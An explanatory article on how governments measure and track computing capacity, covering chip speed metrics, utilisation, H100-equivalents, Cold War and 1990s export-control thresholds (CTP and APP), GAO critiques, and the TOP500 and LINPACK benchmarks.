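# How governments measure and track high-performance computing capacity

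## What computing capacity is and why states count it

High-performance computing is the use of many linked processors on a problem too large for an ordinary computer. A country's computing capacity is roughly how much of this calculation its machines can do. Governments have tried to measure it since at least the 1990s, at first to decide which machines a rival could buy and more recently to see where they stand in AI. They still have no agreed way to measure it. According to the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*, no country had enough data even on its own capacity for AI.

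The older reasons for counting are military. British codebreakers built some of the first electronic computers during the Second World War, and intelligence agencies have kept buying large machines without publishing what they own. Nuclear weapons are the best documented case. The United States ended its underground explosive tests in 1992 and has since relied on simulation to check that its warheads remain safe and would work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs that programme, presented El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, as its latest machine for the work (NNSA, 2024). The United States also worries about rivals having the same ability. In 2021 it added seven Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. In *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing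 Entities to Entity List* (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputing vital to perhaps almost all modern weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones.

AI has given states another, partly commercial reason to count computing capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites a four- to fivefold annual increase since 2010 in the computing used to train notable AI models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that a country with more computing can train stronger models, support more AI companies and run more AI agents.

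### Operations, precision and speed on paper

Most counts start from the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. A FLOP is a unit of computing work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a unit of speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) follows this convention, but many writers use "FLOPs" for both without specifying which they mean. The usual multiples are the teraFLOP/s (10¹² operations per second), the petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵) and the exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸).

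A chip's speed depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Much of physics needs 64 bits because small rounding errors build up over a long simulation. AI models tolerate less precise numbers, so their developers use 16, 8 or sometimes 4 bits, which lets the chip do more operations per second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is a common reference point for computing capacity. It is an AI chip, a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputing hardware, lists its maximum speed as 66.9 teraFLOP/s at 64 bits, 989.4 at 16 bits and 1,978.9 at 8 bits. An H100 speed given without the precision can therefore mislead by a factor of almost thirty.

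Those are "dense" speeds, and Nvidia advertises higher ones. Its H100 datasheet gives 1,979 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, twice Lockwood's figure. The larger number assumes sparsity, meaning that half the values in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them. Ordinary training does not meet that condition, so careful analysts halve the figure. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), for instance, divides Nvidia's 360 petaFLOP/s for a rack of 72 newer GB200 chips by 72 and then by two, which gives 2.5 petaFLOP/s per chip. The name "H100" is also ambiguous, because Nvidia sells the chip on two kinds of board, and the lower-power version has about three-quarters of the speed of the other.

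All of these are peak speeds, the rate at which the hardware could do arithmetic if it were never delayed. Sustained speed is the rate a real program achieves. El Capitan's peak is 2.746 exaFLOP/s, according to *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. NNSA reported 1.742, or 63 per cent of that, on LINPACK, the 64-bit benchmark behind the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, gives the H100's 16-bit peak as 989 teraFLOP/s, the practical maximum for matrix multiplication as about 795, and the average in the team's own training runs as 558. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite benchmark tests that put the practical maximum lower, at 700 to 750.

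Chips are slowed mostly by the movement of data. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, 3.35 terabytes per second on the faster version of the H100. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between chips, up to 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that have to exchange results at every step, so slow links delay all of them. Running a finished model, called inference, usually depends more on memory bandwidth.

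### From one chip to ninety days of work

"Capacity" can mean the speed of a chip, the speed of a cluster, a country's stock of chips, or the work those chips do over a period. A cluster's speed also depends on the numerical precision at which it is measured. Pilz and colleagues define a cluster's performance as the sum of the advertised dense peaks of its AI chips. By that definition, a cluster of 10,000 H100s has a performance of 9.9 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, about 3.6 times El Capitan's 64-bit peak of 2.746 exaFLOP/s. At 64 bits, the same cluster's peak is 0.67 exaFLOP/s, about a quarter of El Capitan's.

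The sum also assumes that the 10,000 chips can work as one. Somala's essay *Ban the H20*, which argues for tighter export controls, quotes An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, as saying that many of China's supposed "10,000-GPU clusters" were really unconnected chips, spread over several sites or of different models. (The H100 is a GPU.) Unconnected chips have the same total speed on paper as a connected cluster but would be of little use for training a leading model, though they could still run smaller ones.

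A country's stock of computing capacity includes the chips in every cluster and server room, and hardly anyone can count them directly. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates their number largely from company accounts. For Nvidia, it splits each quarter's revenue from AI computing between chip models, divides by an estimated price and checks the result against the few totals that Nvidia has disclosed. Up to October 2025, it estimated 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation, compared with the 4 million outside China that Nvidia's chief executive had cited, and 2.5 million of the next generation, Blackwell, compared with his figure of 3 million. That is a decent fit for a method with so many assumptions, but Nvidia is the best-documented seller. In most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

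Epoch AI aims to count chips that sellers have delivered, whether or not anyone has switched them on, and it makes no explicit deduction for retired chips. It estimates that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and at that rate a total six months old is too low by nearly half. A count of chips also doesn't show who uses them. Companies rent computing across borders, so the computing installed in a country can differ a good deal from the computing its companies have access to.

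Work is speed multiplied by time. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, in which 10,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak would do 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Real clusters fall well short, and a common assumption for training is 40 per cent utilisation, the share of the peak that goes into useful arithmetic. The answer is then 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word), which is also the rule of thumb in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The cluster could therefore take a model of 400 billion parameters through some 13 trillion tokens of text. Other plausible assumptions give quite different totals for the same building:

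| Assumption for 10,000 H100s over 90 days | Work done (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Every chip at its 16-bit peak throughout | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 bits, 40 per cent utilisation | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 bits, 40 per cent utilisation | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 bits, 40 per cent utilisation, a quarter of the chips idle | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 bits, 20 per cent utilisation | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 16 bits, 10 per cent utilisation | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |

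The 8-bit row is an upper limit, since developers who train at 8 bits usually keep part of the arithmetic at 16. The 40 per cent figure is reasonable for a well-run training job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta reached 38 to 43 per cent on up to 16,000 H100s. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached 55 per cent on 12,288 chips. Breakdowns reduce usable capacity further. Meta's run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, though automatic recovery kept effective training time above 90 per cent.

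Forty per cent looks too high as an average for all the computing capacity a country owns. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, reviewed large internal clusters and found that training utilisation averaged about 20 per cent over two weeks, against the 35 to 50 per cent that engineers consider healthy. Figures were available for only about a fifth of the workloads. For one of the jobs that looked best, the software gave 54 per cent while counters on the chips showed 26, because the software had miscounted the model's operations. Newer chips do not guarantee better use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21 per cent for training on Nvidia's B300, or 18 per cent when the slow periods after restarts are included. A foreign government that works from sales figures should expect errors at least as large as those of the chips' owner, which can be wrong by a factor of two.

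Inference uses an even smaller share of a chip's peak. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports that one audio model running on a single H100 used about 0.1 per cent of the chip's peak with a simple sequential program. Software that grouped requests raised this to 10 per cent. A smaller model reached only 3.3 per cent even with the better software, because it reached the memory bandwidth limit first.

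### The H100-equivalent and the H20

Analysts use the H100-equivalent, or H100e, to express a country's mixture of chips as a single figure, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense speed at 8 bits by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI uses 8 bits because developers now widely do, and the choice seldom matters much because most chips double their speed each time the bits halve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, cites a later Epoch AI total of 20 million.

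Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy. The standard example of what it leaves out is the H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its limits on arithmetic speed in October 2023. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's raw speed, but its memory is larger, at 96 gigabytes against 80, and faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35.

A rough calculation shows why that matters. A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, fills 70 gigabytes. If the model uses every parameter for every token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory to produce one token for one user. This takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds and an H20 about 17.5. The arithmetic, about two operations per parameter, takes the H100 less than a tenth of a millisecond and the H20 about half a millisecond. The H20 is therefore about a fifth faster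 overall, despite its slower arithmetic.

Published estimates agree with this. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the H20's advantage at over 20 per cent for running language models, shortly before the chip went into mass production. Somala also gives 20 per cent, for peak output, so the two figures may well come from the same source. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users together, because the chip reads the model once for all of them but does more arithmetic for each added user. In the example above, which ignores the memory that each conversation takes up, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at around forty simultaneous users on the H20 and around three hundred on the H100. The H100 is also better at reading long prompts, because a chip can process all the words of a prompt in parallel. The H20 is much weaker than the H100 for training.

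ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to 224,000 H100s by processing speed. The same chips are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s by memory bandwidth, eight times as many. The better measure depends on whether the owner wants to train models or run them.

Some recent estimates use the B300-equivalent, named after a chip that Nvidia released in 2025. At 16 bits, a B300 is worth about two and a half H100s, but 4-bit arithmetic complicates the conversion because the B300 can do it and the H100 cannot. IFP measures computing in B300s at 8 bits and triples the value of each B300 if developers can make full use of 4 bits. If no chips were exported or smuggled to China, IFP expected the United States to gain 21 times as much AI computing as China from chips made in 2026 when counted at 8 bits, and 49 times as much at 4 bits. IFP preferred 8 bits for most purposes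 because, in December 2025, it knew of no leading developer that trained large models at 4 bits and benefited from the extra speed. That reason may not hold for long, because by October 2026 *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* had reported measurements of 4-bit training on a model of 8 billion parameters.

The total also doesn't show how well chips are connected or how concentrated they are. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* describes two hypothetical countries with 2 million H100e each. One has about 1.55 million chips, with its best 300,000 tightly connected in a handful of data centres. The other has around 7 million, mostly old or weak, and its few good ones are scattered over several clusters. The article concludes that only the first country could train the next generation of leading models. The numbers were chosen to make the point, but jobs that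 need more chips do spend a larger share of their time on communication between them.

### What to ask of a count

Every count of computing capacity has to specify what it covers (chips, clusters, a stock of capacity or work done), the unit and the numerical precision. It also matters who supplies the figures and what they gain by reporting or hiding them. A chip seller normally gains from a high figure, which is why Nvidia's datasheet includes the higher speeds its chips reach on sparse calculations. Under an export limit, the seller gains from a low figure if the limit leaves out something customers value. Nvidia built the H20, for example, when the rules restricted arithmetic speed more than memory.

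Owners of machines have their own reasons for disclosing or concealing them. A national laboratory may enter the TOP500 for the prestige of a high rank, but entry is voluntary, and a centre that fears sanctions can stay out. Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell. Cloud companies have records of who rents their machines but little to gain from sharing them. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their computing served firms with headquarters in China, none would give any indication.

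## The supercomputer export thresholds of the 1990s

Export controls first gave computing speed a legal meaning. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep goods with military uses out of the Soviet bloc. Its members disagreed about how strictly to control computers. By the 1970s European manufacturers wanted to sell to the East. Cain's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how the United States kept Britain committed to CoCom by letting it sell its slower machines there while strictly controlling sales of faster ones. This required the allies to agree on which computers counted as fast.

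### Limits on sales to the Soviet bloc

CoCom measured computers by their processing data rate, roughly the number of bits per second that the central processor could handle. The CIA's declassified file *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976) includes a memorandum from about 1974 in which Henry Kissinger passed on the president's decision to raise the limit for simplified approval from 8 million bits per second to 32 million. CoCom would clear a sale below the limit after 28 days if the buyer promised peaceful use and the seller visited the machine regularly, monthly for the faster ones. Officials reviewed anything above the limit case by case, and they could also set the rules aside. In October 1976 the White House approved the sale of a Control Data computer to China on terms that did not meet the safeguards, because the Secretary of State thought the sale served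 American foreign policy.

A new accord that took effect in January 1985 lifted export controls on computers with small memories and speeds below 2 million bits per second, including the Apple II (Lachica, 1985, *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S*). Governments could license machines of 5 to 15 million bits per second themselves, those of 28 to 48 million went to CoCom for a 30-day review, and any of the 15 members could veto a sale above 48 million (Mann, 1985, *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*). The Defense Department called 48 million a "red line", but Commerce officials said that CoCom had explicitly rejected a red line and that the figure only set off closer scrutiny.

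The CIA tried to work out what the Soviet Union already had. In a 1971 memorandum, it counted about 5,200 Soviet computers for the years 1955 to 1969, against 90,000 American ones. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products. The American lead ranged from at least three years for internal memory to more than ten for high-performance magnetic storage.

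The evidence on speed was weaker. Most of it came from Soviet publications, and no one with direct access to the main series of mainframes had confirmed the figures to the analysts. For the SM-4 minicomputer, they preferred a published figure of 215,000 operations per second to the 800,000 that other publications often gave. They estimated production of the Elbrus, the machine most likely to lead to a Soviet supercomputer, at five to ten a year, based on its size and remarks by Soviet scientists. They expected no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first American one. That forecast held up fairly well. A later American study dated the Elbrus-2 to the mid-1980s and gave its speed as 94 million FLOP/s, slightly below the 100 million that was then the American threshold for a supercomputer.

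### Composite theoretical performance

The 100 million figure came from an arrangement the United States made with Japan in 1984, after Japanese companies had begun to compete at the top of the market. For seven years the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. The United States published no rules, and manufacturers came to see its decisions as arbitrary. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a public definition of a supercomputer, 160 million FLOP/s, which was the peak speed of the 1976 Cray-1. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds obsolete and suggested an indexed level instead.

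CoCom adopted a new metric in June 1990. Composite theoretical performance, or CTP, gives a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Regulators calculated it from the hardware alone, because CoCom's members did not want a legal limit to depend on software. There are three steps:

1. For each arithmetic unit, find the rate R, in millions of operations per second, from the time the hardware needs for an addition or multiplication.
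2. Adjust for word length, another name for precision. The adjusted rate is R × (1/3 + word length/96), so a 64-bit unit counts in full and a 32-bit unit counts for two-thirds.
3. Combine the units. If they share a memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others counts for 75 per cent.

In a simplified example, a server has 16 identical 64-bit processors, each running at 200 megahertz and completing one floating-point operation per cycle. R is 200, and the word-length factor is 1. The CTP is 200 + (15 × 0.75 × 200), or 2,450 MTOPS, compared with 3,200 if the processors' rates were simply added together. With 32-bit processors, the CTP would be 1,633 MTOPS. Real ratings were often higher, because a processor with separate units for addition and multiplication counted as more than one. A 16-processor Cray C90, among the fastest machines of the mid-1990s, had a CTP of 21,125 MTOPS.

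Machines whose processors had separate memories received a larger discount. The weight fell in stages from 0.75 to 0.30 as the number of processors rose past 256, and it fell further if the links between them were slow. The formula gave no total for separate computers on an ordinary office network.

### Thresholds, tiers and checks

The United States and Japan set the first CTP threshold, 195 MTOPS, in 1991. Computer companies soon built machines that exceeded it. In February 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics, which made graphics workstations, challenged President Clinton over the limit because the company's products were now above it. American officials then proposed 2,000 MTOPS and settled with Japan on 1,500.

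CoCom closed in 1994, and in January 1996 the United States sorted other countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 could buy almost any computer without a licence. Tier 2 had a fairly high limit, which rose from 33,000 to 45,000 MTOPS by 2000, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a government report on export controls. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy practically nothing. Most of the argument was about the 50 countries in tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs (2000) that these countries had two limits, the lower one for military buyers.

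| Date | Limit for countries such as Russia and China (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian |
| February 2000 | 12,500 for military buyers, 20,000 for civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Over less than eleven years the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, which means that it doubled about once a year.

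The double limit depended on exporters to judge who their customers were. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold computers without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for the 1998 fiscal year, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before they sold any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any reviewing department objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Commerce also had to check each of these machines after delivery. The president could raise the notification level only after reporting to Congress and waiting six months. As a result, the 6,500 MTOPS level of July 1999 did not take effect for notifications until January 2000, and within weeks the president had announced that it would almost double.

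### The search for a defensible threshold

In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) made the most serious attempt to derive the threshold from evidence. The Commerce Department funded the work, and the team had about three months to do it. They argued that a threshold made sense only if some important military work needed a powerful computer, hostile countries were able to use one, and exporting governments could keep such computers away from those countries. The most powerful computer that governments could no longer control therefore set a lower bound for the threshold, and the least demanding military use above that point set an upper bound.

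To find the lower bound, the team looked at how easily a seller could keep track of a machine. Small computers are easy to move, dealers may sell them to customers unknown to the manufacturer, and old ones are resold. A company can keep track of a dozen machines but not tens of thousands, and the companies' own estimates of the number at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Owners could also upgrade machines without the seller's knowledge. With eight of its processors, the server in the example above has a CTP of 1,250 MTOPS, below the 1994 limit. The buyer of a similar real machine with eight processors could have added eight more to reach 2,450 MTOPS.

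By these criteria, the most powerful uncontrollable machines of 1995 were large multiprocessor servers such as Silicon Graphics' Challenge and Cray's CS6400. The team assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its first sale, by which time many units were in use and a second-hand market had formed. This gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The team expected the bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

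For the upper bound, the team asked people who ran military programs to name the smallest machine they could manage with, then looked up its CTP. The team also drew on a Defense Department database of about 700 applications. A large share needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and it concluded that governments could no longer control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon. Two groups of applications remained above the lower bound. One began at around 7,000 MTOPS and included the development of acoustic sensors and some radar imaging, while the other began at around 10,000 and included military weather forecasting. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would therefore put very few additional applications beyond control.

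The result is less exact than it looks because the requirements came from American users, and scientists with poor hardware may find ways to manage with less. The lower bound also depends heavily on the assumed period of two years, which the team admitted might be too long for models that made most of their sales sooner.

Goodman and colleagues also examined foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer could get an equivalent machine without the exporting countries' permission. The Indian weather bureau had received a Cray in 1986 under safeguards that kept other scientists away from it. Partly in response, Indian engineers built their own machines from Western microprocessors. The Param 8600 of 1992 had a peak speed of 1.5 billion FLOP/s, and its makers installed more than 30 Param systems in India and abroad. China's Galaxy-2 reached 400 million FLOP/s the same year. By 1995, though, ordinary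 American servers had overtaken most of these projects, and the American computer industry was the main source of computing power that could not be controlled.

The study seems to have influenced policy. Georgia Tech, where Goodman later taught, describes *Building on the Basics* (1995) as much of the basis for the changes that President Clinton announced in October 1995, and the civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS matches the top of the range that gave up little. The Commerce and Defense Departments released a follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). It used the same method to examine whether the original conditions still held and where a threshold might now go. The Commerce Department's announcement stressed the study's finding that computer technology was changing at an astounding rate. The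 government relaxed the limits again in 1999.

### The auditors' objections

In its 1998 review, GAO was persuaded by neither the 1995 study's evidence nor the government's use of it. GAO objected that the study lacked empirical support for its conclusion that these computers were uncontrollable, and that the team had not assessed how countries of concern could use them. The first criticism is partly fair, because much of the evidence on tracking came from manufacturers, who wanted higher limits. Goodman and colleagues had regarded the second issue as a matter for the intelligence agencies. GAO also summarised the study as finding control too expensive below 7,000 MTOPS, a figure closer to the team's projection for 1996 and 1997 than to its estimate for 1995.

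GAO could not judge whether the July 1999 threshold increase was justified, because officials had based it on the claim that the affected computers were "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, no law or regulation defined them either. The executive branch had also not stated which national security interests the controls were meant to protect.

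In December 2000, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop a country from linking many slower, uncontrolled ones. The following month the president raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) criticised the decision because it acknowledged the spread of clusters but did not address all the military uses of computers at the new level.

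The last increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, was based on a market forecast. IT World Canada's *GAO* reported that the Bush administration expected servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors to become widely available in early 2002, and that it argued other countries would supply such machines if the United States did not. GAO again found the justification inadequate, and its *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis.

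GAO's position was somewhat inconsistent, because if clusters had already defeated the controls, a higher limit on single machines should have done little harm. Its stronger argument was that nobody had established what the limit was still protecting. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues had similarly recommended a list of the applications that controls could still deny to other countries, with a review at least once a year.

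### Did the controls fail, or the metric?

The thousandfold rise in the limit is the simplest evidence that the controls failed. Processors made for offices and homes improved so quickly that each threshold soon covered ordinary commercial products. Intel still publishes CTP ratings, and its Pentium Gold G5620, a cheap desktop processor with two cores, is rated at 218,000 MTOPS, which exceeds the 2002 limit for an entire computer. Clusters weakened the controls further, because a buyer could assemble one from workstations, standard network equipment and free software, none of which anyone could track.

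CTP may have been part of the problem. Goodman and colleagues pointed out that two machines with the same CTP could differ greatly in what they could do, because the metric left out memory capacity and gave little weight to the speed of links between processors. When researchers at NASA moved a set of test programs to workstations, slightly more than half were too large for any workstation they had. The networks in workstation clusters were also ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters of up to about 16 workstations did well on work that divided into independent parts, such as image analysis, but could not compete on weather prediction or certain large systems of equations. A limit on memory and interconnect speed might therefore have protected some applications after raw speed had become cheap.

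A better metric would probably have delayed the problem without solving it. It could not have protected work that could easily be divided among machines, or the many military programs that ran on modest machines. CTP's purpose was to help officials quickly identify exports that deserved a closer look, and Goodman and colleagues thought it did this about as well as any single metric could. They doubted that any form of export control could cover many of the applications that CTP missed.

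The success of the earlier controls is also hard to establish. Goodman and colleagues judged that the controls had worked better than anyone could reasonably have expected during the Cold War, because there were few known cases of a hostile country secretly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer. But in a draft study in the 1976 CIA file, the Commerce Department conceded that its investigators had no systematic way to uncover deliberate diversion, and that more than half of their cases had begun with information from the trade. Supercomputers were so large and rare that a missing one might well have attracted attention, so the judgment of Goodman and colleagues is more credible for them than it would be for smaller computers.

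### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser export control group that succeeded CoCom, agreed to replace CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), which regulators express in weighted teraflops (WT). The United States made the change in April 2006 (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). A Commerce Department advisory committee wrote a manual for exporters, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006).

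In its simplified form, the calculation is shorter than the one for CTP. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the number of 64-bit floating-point operations it can do per clock cycle by its clock speed and by a weight, then adds up the results:

APP = sum of (operations per cycle × clock speed × weight)

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor, the kind in traditional Cray machines, applies one instruction to a long row of numbers and usually gets closer to its peak speed on scientific work. The 16-processor server above has a peak of 0.0032 teraFLOP/s, so its APP is just under 0.001 WT. The first threshold was 0.75 WT, which allowed a machine with non-vector processors a peak of 2.5 teraFLOP/s. APP has no discount for additional processors, which in CTP had served as a rough allowance for the quality of the links between them.

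APP also dropped CTP's adjustment for word length. The regulatory definition, reproduced in Law Insider's *adjusted peak performance definition*, covers only additions and multiplications of 64 bits or more. That suited the physics simulations that worried governments in 2006, but AI chips do most of their computation at 16 bits or fewer. CTP would have given a 16-bit operation half the weight of a 64-bit one, while APP excludes it.

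APP can rank a better AI chip below an older one. The H100's 64-bit peak gives it an APP of about 20 WT. The B300 is much faster at 16 bits, but its designers gave up most of its 64-bit capacity, leaving roughly 1.3 teraFLOP/s. Its APP is therefore about 0.4 WT, roughly a fiftieth of the H100's.

Export controls on computers still use APP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) raised the threshold from 29 to 70 WT to carry out a Wassenaar decision of December 2021. A server with eight H100s is well over the threshold at about 160 WT, while one with eight B300s comes to about 3 WT. The United States now controls AI chips mainly through a separate metric, total processing performance, which, unlike APP, counts low-precision arithmetic. Exporters who apply for a licence for a computer must still state its APP, according to the regulations as last checked by CustomsMobile in August 2026.

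## The TOP500 list and China's absence and return

The TOP500 list uses a speed that the computer's owner has measured, whereas the export metrics rated a computer from its specifications. The list's compilers drew up the first edition in 1993 as a one-off exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany. They made another for an American conference later that year, found the comparison useful, and have published an edition every June and November since, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

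Governments use the TOP500 list to compare themselves with other countries, although it covers only machines whose owners choose to enter them. In 2020 China had more systems on it than any other country. Chinese owners then stopped entering new ones, and in June 2026 one of them returned with the fastest machine on the list.

### How LINPACK produces a score

To enter, an owner runs the LINPACK benchmark and submits the result. LINPACK solves n linear equations in n unknowns at 64-bit precision. Any unknown can appear in any equation, so the coefficients fill an n × n matrix. A run has four steps:

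1. The owner chooses n, and the program fills the matrix with random numbers.
2. The program factorises the matrix into two triangular ones, which takes about 2/3 n³ additions and multiplications.
3. It uses the triangular matrices to find the unknowns, which takes only about 2n² more operations, and checks that the answer is accurate enough.
4. It divides the standard operation count by the time taken:

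speed ≈ (2/3 × n³) / seconds

Microsoft's Eagle, a cluster of 14,400 H100s, finished its run in 1,950 seconds and scored 561.2 petaFLOP/s. That implies about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, enough to solve some 11.8 million equations. At eight bytes per number, the matrix would take up 1.1 petabytes, nearly all the memory on the chips. Owners usually choose the largest problem that fits, because the arithmetic grows with the cube of the number of equations but the data only with its square. On a larger problem, the chips do more work on each number they fetch, so slow memory slows them down less.

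The list gives each system's measured speed, Rmax, and its theoretical peak, Rpeak. The ratio between them varies widely. In the June 2026 edition (TOP500, 2026), Japan's Fugaku reached 82 per cent of its peak, while Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, reached 51 per cent. Rpeak can also understate a system's maximum speed, because the compilers calculate it from the processors' advertised clock rate, which many chips can exceed. They give Eagle a peak of 847 petaFLOP/s, but its 14,400 H100s would reach 963 petaFLOP/s at Nvidia's maximum 64-bit speed.

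### Two companion tests

LINPACK suits machines that are strong in arithmetic, but many scientific programs do not. The list's compilers therefore publish results from two other benchmarks, for which submission is also voluntary.

The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, or HPCG, solves a system of equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. Such systems are common in simulations of heat or airflow, where each point on a grid depends only on its neighbours. The program starts from a guess and improves it in repeated passes. It does very little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so its score depends mostly on memory and the links between processors. Most large machines score below 1 per cent of their peak.

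HPL-MxP (formerly HPL-AI) solves the same kind of problem as LINPACK but lets the machine do most of the calculation at low precision. According to the encyclopedia entry *Fugaku (supercomputer)*, the program factorises the matrix, likely in 16-bit arithmetic, then repeatedly refines the answer until it is accurate to 64 bits. The score shows roughly how much a machine gains from the kind of arithmetic AI uses.

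| Machine, June 2026 | LINPACK (petaFLOP/s) | Share of peak | HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | HPL-MxP (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 80% | 22.0 | 7.9 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 64% | 17.4 | 16.7 |
| Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 66% | 14.1 | 11.4 |
| Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 51% | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 82% | 16.0 | 2.0 |

Machines rank differently depending on the benchmark. Fugaku is ninth on LINPACK but third on HPCG, where its score is almost three times Aurora's. Aurora is fourth on LINPACK and second on HPL-MxP. But the companion rankings are less complete than the main one. JUPITER Booster, the German machine in fifth place on LINPACK, had no HPCG result in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). Pilz and colleagues note that few owners have adopted HPL-MxP or MLPerf, another benchmark closer to AI work.

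### A gauge of national standing

In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, scored 93 petaFLOP/s on LINPACK, nearly three times the previous record. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy responded by holding a meeting that September with about 60 people, 40 of them from government. According to the agencies' report, *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016), the participants judged that China had become a near-peer of the United States, and many thought it could lead as early as 2020. They warned that losing the lead would severely compromise national security, and that the United States might misjudge a Chinese weapon if it could not follow the simulations behind the weapon.

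The LINPACK score prompted the meeting, but the participants relied on other evidence too. Chinese engineers had designed and made the processors themselves. Three of the six finalists for that year's Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific work on supercomputers, were Chinese teams using the machine, and no Chinese team had been a finalist before. This mattered because the participants thought earlier Chinese systems had been impressive only at running benchmarks. They also recorded TaihuLight's main weakness, slow memory. On the HPCG benchmark, it reached only 0.3 per cent of its peak performance.

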